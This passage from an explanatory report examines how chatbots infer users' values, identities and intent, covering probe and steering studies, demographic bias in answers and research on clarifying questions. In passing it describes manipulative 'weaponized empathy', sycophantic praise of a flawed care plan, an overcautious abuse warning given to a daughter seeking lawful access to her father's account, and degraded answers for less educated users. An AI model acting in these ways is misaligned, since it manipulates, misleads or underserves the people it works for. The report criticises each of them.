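- It confused similar feelings. A woman who had joked about being embarrassed to exist got 6 for avoiding public shame, but she had given herself 3 because she doesn't much care what others think.
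- It exaggerated. A man who enjoyed provoking the chatbot to see how it reacted got 5 for wanting power over people, against his own 2.

The PVQ isn't a perfect standard either, and some participants thought the system had picked up something they had missed. One PhD student said a wish to be rich "kind of leaks through in my chat", and conceded that the system sometimes captured his views better than his own answers did.

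### Why a convincing profile may be wrong

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. This is weak evidence that the system had understood theirs, because the statement was about AI in general and a person can be impressed by a profile that is wrong in places. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one from their questionnaire and five preferred the system's.

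The explanations could also change how participants saw themselves. The man with the low score for national security read that he never thought about the subject and said, "Wait, this one is really true." If he had then changed his own rating from 5 to 2, the measured agreement would have risen even though the system's original guess was no better. Sometimes a revision is justified. A woman who had rated caring for nature 5 accepted the system's 2 as fair because she did little about it, but she had rated how much she cared, while the system's score was based on what she did. Researchers therefore need to record people's own ratings before showing them a profile, as Yun and colleagues did with the PVQ, and treat later approval as a separate result.

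Yun and colleagues worry about the same persuasiveness in commercial products. They use the term "weaponized empathy" for responses that sound caring and understanding but serve to steer the user or extract information from her. Suppose a home-care company's chatbot has learned that the daughter puts duty first. It could tell her that someone so devoted would never settle for the basic care plan. The chatbot would be right about her values but use them against her interests. The study didn't test this, and its chatbot had no hidden aim. The concern came partly from worst cases participants imagined, and 17 of the 20 worried about companies building value profiles.

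### Choosing between the sources

None of these studies compared all four sources on the same people and decisions, so the accuracy figures in the table measure different things and can't be used to rank the sources.

| Source | Burden on the user | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questionnaire | 21 to 57 ratings, once | About 53% of pairs of values in the right order for a concrete situation, against 50% by chance | Describes the user in general, or as she would like to be |
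| Her own words about the decision | A sentence or two each time | Answers fitted the stated values in 95.3% of cases, in one combined task | She reports what others expect, or the system misreads her |
| Past choices or ratings | Almost none if they already exist | A written profile kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings | A liking for useful or well-written answers passes for a value |
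| Chat history | No extra effort, but hours of private conversation | 63.6% of ratings within one point, average kappa about 0.25 | Silence passes for indifference, and a remark for a priority |

The last two sources depend most on the system's interpretation, although they are appealing because they require little effort from the user. A decision as important as the daughter's justifies the small effort of answering one question.

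### A procedure for developers

The chatbot should first check whether the user's priorities would change its advice. If they would, it can ask "What matters most to you in this decision?" without limiting her to a list of answers. If she only wants to know how long a visa takes, it shouldn't ask.

**A general profile is weak evidence.** Suppose the daughter's questionnaire puts independence above family, and that this ranking has a 53% chance of holding for this decision. She then says that her parents come first, which people say 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it isn't. The odds that family comes first are now (0.47 × 0.9) to (0.53 × 0.1), about 8 to 1, or 89%. Without the questionnaire, starting from even odds, the probability would have been 90%. The profile should therefore have almost no influence once she has spoken. Before that, it can suggest what to ask,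 but it shouldn't decide the advice.

For each value it attributes to a user, the system should record the user's words or choice, the date, the situation, and whether the user stated the value or a model inferred it. "Complained in March that her mother rings too often; a model inferred a wish for independence" is a better entry than "Puts independence first" because the user or a later model can see how little evidence supports the inference. Yun and colleagues recommend linking each inference to the messages behind it and giving reasons for and against it. If the user has never mentioned a value, the system should leave it blank instead of giving it a low score.

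**Beliefs about a user should expire.** Yun and colleagues warn that a system can treat a passing state, such as stress before an exam, as a lasting trait. The research doesn't establish how long a chatbot should keep an entry, but the type of evidence suggests a sensible order. An inference from one bad day should end with the conversation unless she confirms it. A priority she stated for the job offer should expire once she has decided. A general statement such as "my faith guides most of what I do" can last longer, though the chatbot should check it before relying on it in another serious decision. If the firm makes her a new offer next year, the chatbot should ask her again, because her father may have recovered or her brother may have moved home.

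## When the system guesses values from names, language and other cues

The eldest daughter may never tell the chatbot what she values, but it still has her name, her dialect and whatever she has mentioned in passing. A model can adapt its answers to such cues without being asked, which researchers call implicit personalisation. It often guesses a user's values from a group they seem to belong to. For example, it might infer the daughter's nationality from her name, and then her values from that nationality.

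### From a cue to a changed answer

Suppose she mentions that she is cooking jollof rice for a cousin's wedding. This cue alters the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Part of the resulting pattern may work like a description of the user, such as "West African woman". When she later asks about the job abroad, the model computes its answer from the altered numbers and may write more about her parents than it otherwise would, but she sees only the answer.

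Researchers can look for the hidden description with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's activations. For each group *g*, the probe learns a list of weights and calculates a score:

score for group *g* = *w<sub>g</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>g</sub>*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w<sub>g</sub>* is the list of weights and *b<sub>g</sub>* is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The probe predicts the group with the highest score.

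Steering uses the same weights to change the activations instead of reading them. The researcher picks a group and a strength *N*, and adds the weights to the activations while the model is working:

*h*′ = *h* + *N* × *w<sub>g</sub>*

This example uses two numbers, though real activations contain thousands. Let *h* be (1, 2), the weights for "female" (0, 1), the weights for "male" (1, 0) and both constants zero. The scores are 2 for female and 1 for male, so the probe predicts "female". Steering towards "male" with *N* = 3 changes *h* to (4, 2). The scores are now 2 for female and 4 for male, and the model writes its answer from the changed *h*.

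### When hobbies override a stated identity

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used both techniques on three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. A simulated user said hello, with or without stating an age, gender, race or socio-economic status, and then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, and others, such as miso soup or beer, were stereotypical of some group. They trained the probes only on the introductions, which contained no stereotypes.

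Stereotypical topics changed the probes' results even when users stated no identity. With stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, a user asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

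In other conversations, the user's stated identity clashed with the stereotypes tied to the topics, as when a man talks about designing clothes. Stating an identity usually weakened the effect of the stereotypes but didn't always remove it. Gemma was the most affected by them. For users who said they were white or non-binary, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe predicted the stereotyped group 56.4% to 74.2% of the time and the stated group 23.9% to 39.3% of the time. Llama's probe matched most stated identities but still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

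Steering the models towards the user's stated identity largely corrected this. The researchers checked by having the models complete sentences such as "I think the race of this user is". After steering, the stated group was the most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. When the steering was too strong, the models answered with only the group's name.

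When users had said nothing about themselves, steering the models towards "no information" did not work. The models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. The technique could restore something a user had said, but it couldn't make a model neutral about a user who had disclosed nothing, which is what a chatbot usually has to be.

A probe also can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. Six questions about miso soup and similar things may shift the activations because the conversation is about Asian food, regardless of who the user is.

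### Tracing the signal to the recommendation

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether changes inside a model occur together with changes in its answers. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of dialogues on the same topics that differed only in whether the user's turns contained cues to a race, gender or age. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 50 pairs for each of nine groups.

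For each pair of dialogues, the researchers subtracted the activations after the neutral dialogue from those after the cued one. The larger this difference was, the more the film list tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, but cues suggesting a white user changed none of them significantly, and the correlation for those cues was weak. When a dialogue contained cues to two identities, the films changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate changes.

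To test cause and effect, Yan and colleagues averaged the differences for one kind of cue into a single direction *v*, of length 1, and subtracted it from the activations in three of the models:

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*v* · *h*)*v*

With *α* = 1 this removes the component exactly, and larger values reverse its sign. At *α* = 5, removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B cut the share of race-associated films by 12.8 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a film per list, in dialogues that also contained age cues. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

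Subtraction usually worked better than a written instruction to ignore demographics, which sometimes made Mistral's recommendations more stereotyped. The largest advantage reported for Qwen3-8B, 9.2 times, is less impressive than it sounds because both shifts were small (0.055 against 0.006). Where subtraction had its largest effect on that model, the advantage was 5.9 times (0.306 against 0.052).

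The method was less reliable at removing one identity's influence while leaving another's intact. It significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of 18 settings, and the other identity's content stayed the same in only three of those. Yan and colleagues also can't say whether they removed an inference about the user or the influence of the topics, since a cue such as a Kwanzaa celebration is both a sign of identity and a topic. They regard the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished fix.

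### Names, dialects and chat histories

Researchers have studied names more than other cues, partly because products store them. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) described how ChatGPT keeps a user's name for later conversations and found that the chatbot's answers varied statistically with the name. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that models make strong assumptions about a user's culture when a prompt includes a name.

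More recent experiments compare names with other cues. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They used a stored name, an earlier chat or a plain statement to signal that an American user was Black or white, and also rewrote the requests in African American English. They then asked each model to infer the user's race. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven older models six kinds of cue to age, gender or race. For each cue, they made 24 comparisons and counted how many showed a significant difference between groups.

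| Cue | Black users whom GPT-5.2 identified as Black (Tonneau and colleagues) | Comparisons with a group difference (Weeber and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity stated outright | 99.3% | 20 of 24, when the user stated it |
| Name | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names | 1 of 24, with the name in the system prompt |
| Dialect | 9.7% | Not tested |
| Earlier chats with a real person | Under 2% | 9 of 24 |

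The low percentages may understate what GPT-5.2 inferred, because it tended to answer "unknown" and models often don't state information that a probe can detect inside them. They still suggest that a name is a much weaker signal than an explicit statement. Voice may also be a weak signal. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), speech models adapted to a stated gender but made limited use of age and gender cues in the voice.

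A cue can also change a model's answer without the model identifying the user's group. OLMo never inferred that a user writing African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. Across the experiment, answers for Black and white users with the same kind of cue were more alike (a correlation of 0.98) than answers for the same group with different cues (0.66). The racial gap reversed between cues in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. A developer who tests only names could therefore conclude that a product favours one group when a test using dialect would show the opposite.

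Most of these tasks have little to do with values. In the one closest to the daughter's dilemma, Weeber and colleagues showed the models Reddit disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. This task also produced group differences most often, in 11 of 18 comparisons.

### When the facts change as well as the tone

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) uses real conversations from PRISM, the dataset of rated chats, and adds a question whose answer shouldn't depend on who is asking. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B changed their answers significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half the questions in some subjects. The models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms. The largest average gap by gender or ethnicity in the salaries they suggested was just over $400.

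"More than half" includes every question with a detectable difference, however small. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the experiment with three other models in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* and measured the size of the differences. Where the gap was significant, the recommended salaries for the groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average and $571 at most. In the other subjects, these groups received different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of 50. Two individual conversations could lead to recommended salaries $20,000 apart.

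The topics users had discussed earlier explained more of this variation than the groups they belonged to. An earlier chat about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and one about budgets or job hunting lowered it. For Gemma 3 12B, the salaries recommended to two users from the same group differed by $1,494 on average if they had discussed the same topic and by $1,678 if they hadn't. For users from different groups, the figures were $1,508 and $1,681. Discussing different topics therefore widened the gap by more than $170, while belonging to different groups widened it by at most $14.

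The models also struggled to work out who the users were. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of seven characteristics, gender and English proficiency. The probe scored 98.8% on Gemma, but it was tested on template conversations full of stereotypes. Real users rarely give so many stereotyped cues, so the 2026 results are a better guide to ordinary use.

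They are only partly reassuring. Younger people talk more about job hunting, so they get slightly lower salary advice even if the model hasn't identified their age. The daughter faces a similar problem if she spends a month asking about household budgets and then asks what salary to request abroad. A lower figure would be a mistake whatever her background, and telling the model to disregard user characteristics may not prevent it, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that such an instruction helped only with political questions.

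Dialect can also reduce accuracy. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to rewrite factual questions in six varieties of English. On yes-or-no questions from Google searches, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 87.7% in standard American English to 85.8% in African American English and 84.6% in Singaporean English. Mistral 7B's fell from 85.4% to 82.6% and 79.8%. They also report losses of around 20 points, but these are for a smaller model and include only questions it had answered correctly in standard English, so its accuracy could only fall.

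Much of the loss came from specific grammar rules, such as leaving out "is" or using "y'all". Each of three such rules accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions where it applied. This looks more like trouble understanding the sentence than a judgment about the speaker, so removing the model's guess about the user's race probably wouldn't prevent the loss. The models are small or old, and software may not write a dialect the way its speakers do.

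A description of the user can have a similar effect. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) put short biographies before factual questions. The models, including GPT-4, gave fewer correct answers when the biography suggested that the user was less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

### Guessing a user's politics

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) came closer to testing inferred values. The researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, one of two sets of four opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. One set matched typical Republican views and the other typical Democratic views, but neither named a party. They supplied the opinions through either ChatGPT's custom instructions or its memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared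 the answers with those from an account that had expressed no opinions.

When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested securing the border, supporting school choice and restoring accountability in government to the user whose custom instructions contained Republican opinions. It suggested education funding, electoral reform and clean energy to the user with Democratic opinions. Neither user had mentioned immigration or energy. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and border enforcement to the Republican user. When asked whether America needs voter registration, it said yes to everyone, but described problems with the current system only to the Democratic and neutral users. This omission is a difference in substance that users can't easily notice.

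The statistical evidence is weaker than these examples. The researchers measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words across both. With custom instructions, the Democratic user's answers had a similarity of 0.32 to the neutral ones, compared with 0.26 for the Republican user's, which fits earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left. But the Republican answers from memory and those from custom instructions had a similarity of only 0.23, slightly lower than the 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic answers from memory. The researchers also asked six of the eight questions only once per condition, so some differences could be due to chance. The border advice is hard to dismiss as chance because it appeared in answers to two questions.

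### Two inferences that can each fail

Guessing someone's values through a group takes two inferences, from the cue to the group and from the group to the person's values, and either can be wrong. The daughter could have a Nigerian name because she married a Nigerian, or she could be Nigerian and put her career first. In the ChatGPT experiment, someone could hold all four Republican opinions and still favour open borders.

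Suppose that 80% of users with a certain name belong to a group, that 60% of the group puts family duty first, and that 40% of everyone else does. If the name reveals nothing more about values, the chance that this user puts family duty first is:

(0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56

The guess is right 56% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. A chatbot that framed its advice around family duty for everyone with that name would choose the wrong frame for 44% of them. Even a cue that identified the group perfectly would raise accuracy only to 60%.

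The 80% is the share of people with the name who belong to the group, but it is also easy to misread as the share of the group who have the name. If 80% of the group and 20% of other people have such names, and the group makes up a tenth of users, then 31% of the people with those names belong to it. The chance that one of them puts family duty first is then 46%, so the chatbot would be right more often if it guessed that they don't.

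### When to ask and when to adapt

Inferring values from cues takes no effort from the user, and it can be done for people who will never fill in a questionnaire or open a settings page. The best argument for using cues is that ignoring them leaves the default framing in place. For someone who puts family first, advice based on a roughly correct guess could be better than advice written for someone with different priorities.

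A chatbot can avoid its default without guessing, by asking the user or by framing its answer in more than one way. Guessing serves people badly when they differ from their group, and some of them turned to a chatbot because of that difference. It also intrudes on privacy, since the system may infer a religion or ethnicity that the user chose not to mention. She probably can't find out what the model guessed by asking it.

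A cue to someone's values therefore justifies asking a question at most, and only if the answer could change the advice. The answer is far more informative than the cue. If people describe their priorities correctly 90% of the time, as assumed earlier, the daughter's answer raises the 56% estimate to 92% or lowers it to 12%. The question shouldn't mention the group, because wording such as "Is family important to you, as a Nigerian?" shows her that the chatbot has already categorised her. "How much do your parents' wishes matter to you here?" avoids this and works even if the guess about her background is wrong.

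The chatbot can change its answer without asking when the cue is direct evidence of what it is adapting to. If a user writes in Portuguese, it should reply in Portuguese. If she calls herself the eldest, it can discuss what her family expects of the eldest, but it shouldn't assume that she agrees. A guess about which group a user belongs to can also justify a change when adapting wrongly would do little harm but failing to adapt could do serious harm. Yan and colleagues give the example of a user who seems to be a child, for whom age-appropriate films may be a sensible precaution. An adult who gets the same list loses little and can tell the chatbot that it guessed wrong.

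No guess about identity should change a salary estimate, a legal right or the advice to see a doctor. If age or sex affects a medical answer, the chatbot should ask for it. For factual requests, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suggest generating several answers and giving the user the one most of them agree on. This would reduce random variation, but if the same cue influences every answer, the majority will share the error. To prevent this, the developer would have to generate some of the answers without the user's name and history.

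## Working out what the user wants from this request

Even if a chatbot knows that the eldest daughter puts her parents first, it still has to work out what she wants from each message. Suppose she writes, "Write an email asking the firm for more time." A chatbot can understand this request on at least four levels.

- The literal request is for an email that asks for more time.
- Her immediate goal is a message she can send today and that the firm is likely to accept.
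- The purpose behind it is to arrange her parents' care before she moves.
- After reflection, she might want something slightly different. Two more weeks to decide won't help if her parents need her until spring, so she may really need a later start date. She may also prefer not to tell a new employer about her mother's falls.

A polite two-line email would satisfy the literal request but leave the firm to guess whether she means days or months. Getting the deeper levels right is more useful, but the chatbot has less evidence about them. It can read her words and infer her immediate goal from Friday's deadline, but her purpose may depend on things she has never mentioned, and she hasn't done the reflecting yet. It therefore makes sense to act on the first two levels and raise the others with her. The chatbot could write the email and add, "If you need the time to arrange care, you could ask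 to start in spring instead."

### Comfort, help, criticism and suspicion

The table gives four ways to misread the daughter.

| She writes | She wants | The chatbot gives her |
|---|---|---|
| "Mum cried when I told her. I don't know what to do." | Comfort | A list of care options and a timetable for deciding |
| "What does a live-in carer cost?" | Practical help | Three paragraphs on what children owe their parents, then a price |
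| "Here's my plan for sharing the care with my brother. What do you think?" | Criticism, before her brother sees it | Praise for a thoughtful plan |
| "How can I get into my father's bank account?" | A lawful way to pay his bills while he is in hospital | A warning about financial abuse of the elderly |

In the first case, the chatbot took "I don't know what to do" literally. People often say this to describe how they feel, and a sister would probably understand it that way.

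In the moral lecture, the chatbot makes the opposite mistake. It looks for a deeper question behind a simple one about money, and it also brings in values she hasn't raised. A lecture on setting healthy boundaries would be the same mistake with different values.

Praising the plan is sycophantic. She is unlikely to object to the praise, so she may not find out that the plan is unfair until her brother points out that he has every weekend.

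Suspicion is harder to avoid, because some people who ask about a parent's bank account intend to steal from it. But the chatbot doesn't have to decide whether this user is one of them. It can explain how a power of attorney works and what documents the bank will need, which solves her problem and is of very little use to a thief.

These errors also differ in cost. Three unwanted paragraphs waste a minute, whereas a timetable sent to someone in tears may end the conversation.

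### How a misreading lasts through a conversation

If a chatbot misreads a request early on, it can misinterpret later messages too. Suppose the daughter again wants a letter asking for a later start, but gives the details one message at a time. When she writes that the firm wants an answer by Friday, the chatbot assumes that she wants help choosing and compares the two options. She adds that her parents need her until spring, and it lists this as a reason to stay. She then mentions that the manager seemed flexible, and it lists that as a reason to go. She never tells the chatbot that it has misunderstood, so it keeps comparing the options.

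Laban and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with tasks that have a checkable answer. They gave models the same instructions either complete in a single message or split into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. All the models did substantially worse with the pieces. They tended to make assumptions before they had the necessary information and then stick to them. Laban and colleagues called this getting "lost in conversation" and attributed it mainly to unreliable models, which developers should train to handle longer exchanges.

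Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that guessing early is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. They think the problem is that people express the same intent in different ways, but a model interprets everyone as it would an average user. For example, it may take a fragment such as "and my parents need me until spring" as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction.

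They separate the two abilities with a formula:

P(good answer | conversation) = sum over possible intents of P(good answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

Suppose a chatbot writes a good letter 95% of the time when it knows that the daughter wants one, but the conversation so far makes it only 60% sure that she does. If no other answer would help her, the chance of a good answer is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. Understanding better what she wants could raise that by up to 38 percentage points, compared with at most three for writing better letters.

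To interpret users' requests more accurately, Liu and colleagues put a second language model, a "mediator", between the user and the assistant. They paired failed conversations with the complete instruction for the same task, using five examples from each type of task. A language model compared the two in each pair and wrote general rules for interpreting such conversations. For example, the mediator should collect details only from the user's messages, ignoring the assistant's guesses, and should assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. The mediator used the rules to rewrite each new conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answered.

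The table gives average scores out of 100 on four kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, choosing actions and solving maths problems.

| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper reports a score of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with complete instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. Rewriting recovered roughly 60% of the loss for all three models. It also made the answers more consistent. When GPT-5.2 attempted the same task five times, the average gap between its best and worst scores fell from 53 points to 37.

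Adding memory of the conversation didn't have the same benefit. With GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the score from 53.6 to 54.7, and the memory system Mem0 raised it to 56.5. The model already had the facts but hadn't identified what the user wanted done with them.

These results are good evidence that a model can fail a task it is able to do because of how it reads the conversation, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the necessary information. But in this test, the simulated user had revealed all the pieces by the end, and the mediator recovered much of the loss using only the conversation and some general rules. A better model might learn to do the same without a mediator. Liu and colleagues also cite Laban's results to claim that the loss is constant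 across models at about 60%, but it ranged from 36% to 47% in their own runs.

The experiment didn't test adaptation to individuals either, because one kind of simulated user produced all the conversations. The rules that worked were about fragmentary instructions in general, not one person's habits. Much of the benefit may have come from removing the assistant's wrong guesses, which would fit Laban's explanation just as well.

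A similar step could help with advice. After a few turns, the chatbot could restate the request using only what the daughter has said: "You'd like to accept the job but start in spring, and you need to tell the firm by Friday. Shall I write that?" Showing her the restatement is safer than rewriting her words without her seeing the result, because a mediator can misread her too.

### Why chatbots seldom ask

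The simplest way to resolve an unclear request is to ask about it, but most tested models rarely do. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) examined whether models fail to detect ambiguity or detect it and answer anyway. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

When Su and Cardie asked the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when the researchers simply asked them the questions, the models almost always answered instead of asking for clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less, although the passages didn't reveal, for example, which Annie the user had in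 mind.

The models may be worse at recognising ambiguity than the 60% to 80% suggests. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgments reflect a tendency to say "ambiguous" when asked. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency and recognised only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions. Still, the gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it is large. Su and Cardie attribute it to training in which human raters reward answers that seem useful, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

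*AskBench* measures how much failing to ask matters. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed important details from 400 questions in medicine, mathematics, science and general reasoning. For instance, a question about a 65-year-old diabetic with sudden chest pain became one about "a patient" with chest pain. The model had up to three turns to ask for the missing details. Another language model played the user and revealed only what the first model asked for.

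In 12.4% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained every missing detail before answering, and GPT-4.1 did so in 11.8%. But they answered 56.7% and 49.5% of the questions correctly, so some of the missing details were evidently unnecessary or easy to guess. The benchmark therefore overstates how often a model needs to ask.

Models did much better at correcting a user's mistakes. In a second set of 400 questions, the user confidently stated something false. Gemini corrected every false claim before answering in 74.9% of cases. A chatbot may therefore be more likely to challenge the daughter's statement that employers never delay a start date than to ask why she wants a delay.

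Zhao and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to ask about missing details. Before the final turn, the model lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking an irrelevant question. It gained 0.8 for asking about some of the missing details and 1 for asking about all of them. On the final turn, it gained 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer, and lost 2 if it was still asking questions.

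After training, the model obtained all the missing details in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%, and its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. Its score on medical questions with no missing details also rose, from 65.3% to 93.6%, which suggests that some of the improvement in accuracy came from becoming better at medicine rather than from asking for details.

Training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of tasks, the original model answered every clear request directly, but the trained one did so only 62.5% of the time. These percentages could come from a test with as few as eight clear requests, so the exact figure means little. But any developer who rewards a model for asking questions runs this risk. Users will soon get irritated if they ask what a visa costs and are asked about their goals instead.

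### Using a model's own disagreement

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, try to make a model more selective about when it asks clarifying questions, without further training. Their method, belief-augmented generation, has the model write ten separate answers to the same question and then read them all. If the answers agree, it replies. If they reflect different interpretations of the question, it asks the user which one they meant. If they share an interpretation but give conflicting facts, it says that it doesn't know.

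The ten drafts answering the daughter's message about Friday's deadline might include six comparisons of the options, three letters and one short message of comfort. That spread would be a good reason to ask her what she wants. Ten comparisons would be less reassuring than they look, because a model that strongly tends to treat such messages as dilemmas would produce them whatever she wanted.

The researchers tested six models on 1,832 factual questions. By default, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of the questions. The best version of the method for each model raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points. This figure excludes questions a model declined to answer, so part of the gain comes from skipping hard questions. Skipping was the main source of the gain for the two Qwen models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model tested, improved from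 59.1% to 69.8%, and asking, declining and answering contributed more evenly to its gain.

The method was hardly better than chance at identifying ambiguous questions. About 58.5% of all the questions were ambiguous, compared with 55% to 64% of those the models chose to ask about, depending on the model. Sometimes a model that didn't know a fact invented an ambiguity to explain its conflicting answers, for example by making up a film adaptation. An adviser could similarly ask the daughter which of two visa schemes she means when only one exists.

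Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether asking users reveals goals they have left out. In their opening example, someone tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

The experiment itself used 500 planning puzzles about things like stacking blocks and directing robotic rovers. Each puzzle concealed some of the user's goals, but the model could see the plan that the user expected it to follow. None of the four models asked a question unprompted. This isn't strong evidence of reluctance, since the prompt told them to state the goals and didn't mention asking. When the researchers told three of the models to ask, with another language model playing the user, the results varied:

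- Gemma 4 26B identified all the goals, with no extra ones, in 42% of the block puzzles, up from 13%.
- Qwen3.5 27B did worse on the rover puzzles, falling from 52% to 37%.

Qwen seems to have read too much into the replies. Goals that the user didn't have appeared in 34% of its rover answers, up from 5%. The simulated user also sometimes gave wrong or confusing replies, as real users do. A chatbot that asks the daughter about her plans could likewise conclude that she wants to move her parents abroad, when she only mentioned that her mother likes the sea.

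None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may well ask clarifying questions more often. The tests covered missing facts and hidden goals in tasks with known answers, so they don't show how often a chatbot offers advice to someone who wants comfort. This misreading may be harder to detect because the message contains no obvious gap.

### A rule for asking or answering

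A question is worthwhile if it is likely to prevent a mistake that costs more than the question does. For a single request, this gives a simple rule:

ask if (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the chatbot's best reading is right, *L* is the user's loss from an answer based on a wrong reading, and *c* is the burden of being asked to clarify. Horvitz and Paek, whom Baan and colleagues cite, applied this idea in 2000, using expected utility to decide when a spoken dialogue system should ask for clarification.

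Suppose a wrong answer causes the daughter 10 units of lost time and annoyance, and a question causes 1. If the chatbot is 70% sure she wants a comparison, answering causes an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, more than asking would, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, so it should answer. At 90%, asking and answering cause the same expected loss.

This assumes that every question produces a useful reply. If only half do, the expected benefit halves and the break-even point falls to 80%. In Baan and colleagues' experiment, users' replies reduced the spread of possible answers by 54% for Gemini but by 20% or less for the other five models. Weaker models should therefore probably ask fewer questions, because they make poorer use of the replies.

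The chatbot can also answer and state its assumption. For example, it could write the letter and begin its reply, "I've assumed you want to accept and start later. If you're still deciding, tell me and I'll compare the options." Suppose the extra sentences add a loss of 0.2 units, and a wrong reading now causes a loss of 2 units instead of 10, because she can spot and correct it immediately. The table gives the expected loss for each choice.

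| Confidence in the reading | Answer without comment | Ask first | Answer and state the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | **1.0** | 1.2 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 1.0 | **0.8** |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.0 | **0.3** |
| 99% | **0.1** | 1.0 | 0.22 |

With these figures, asking is best when the chatbot is less than 60% confident about what the user wants, and stating the assumption is best from 60% to 97.5%. Stating the assumption also suits people who expect an immediate answer. Liu and colleagues give that expectation as a reason not to rely on clarifying questions.

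Acting on a stated assumption works only if the user can easily undo a mistake. If the chatbot emails a firm on the user's behalf, a note saying "I assumed you wanted to decline" doesn't help after the firm has the message, so the chatbot should ask first, even when it is fairly sure. It should also ask when an answer could hurt. After a terrible day, a user may want criticism of her plan or only encouragement, and a frank list of faults could be hard to take back.

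When a request has two likely readings and each needs only a short answer, the chatbot can cover both. If a user writes about her mother crying, the chatbot could reply with a sentence or two of sympathy and then offer to talk through the options whenever she is ready. This is better than asking "Do you want comfort or advice?", which makes her manage the conversation when she is upset.

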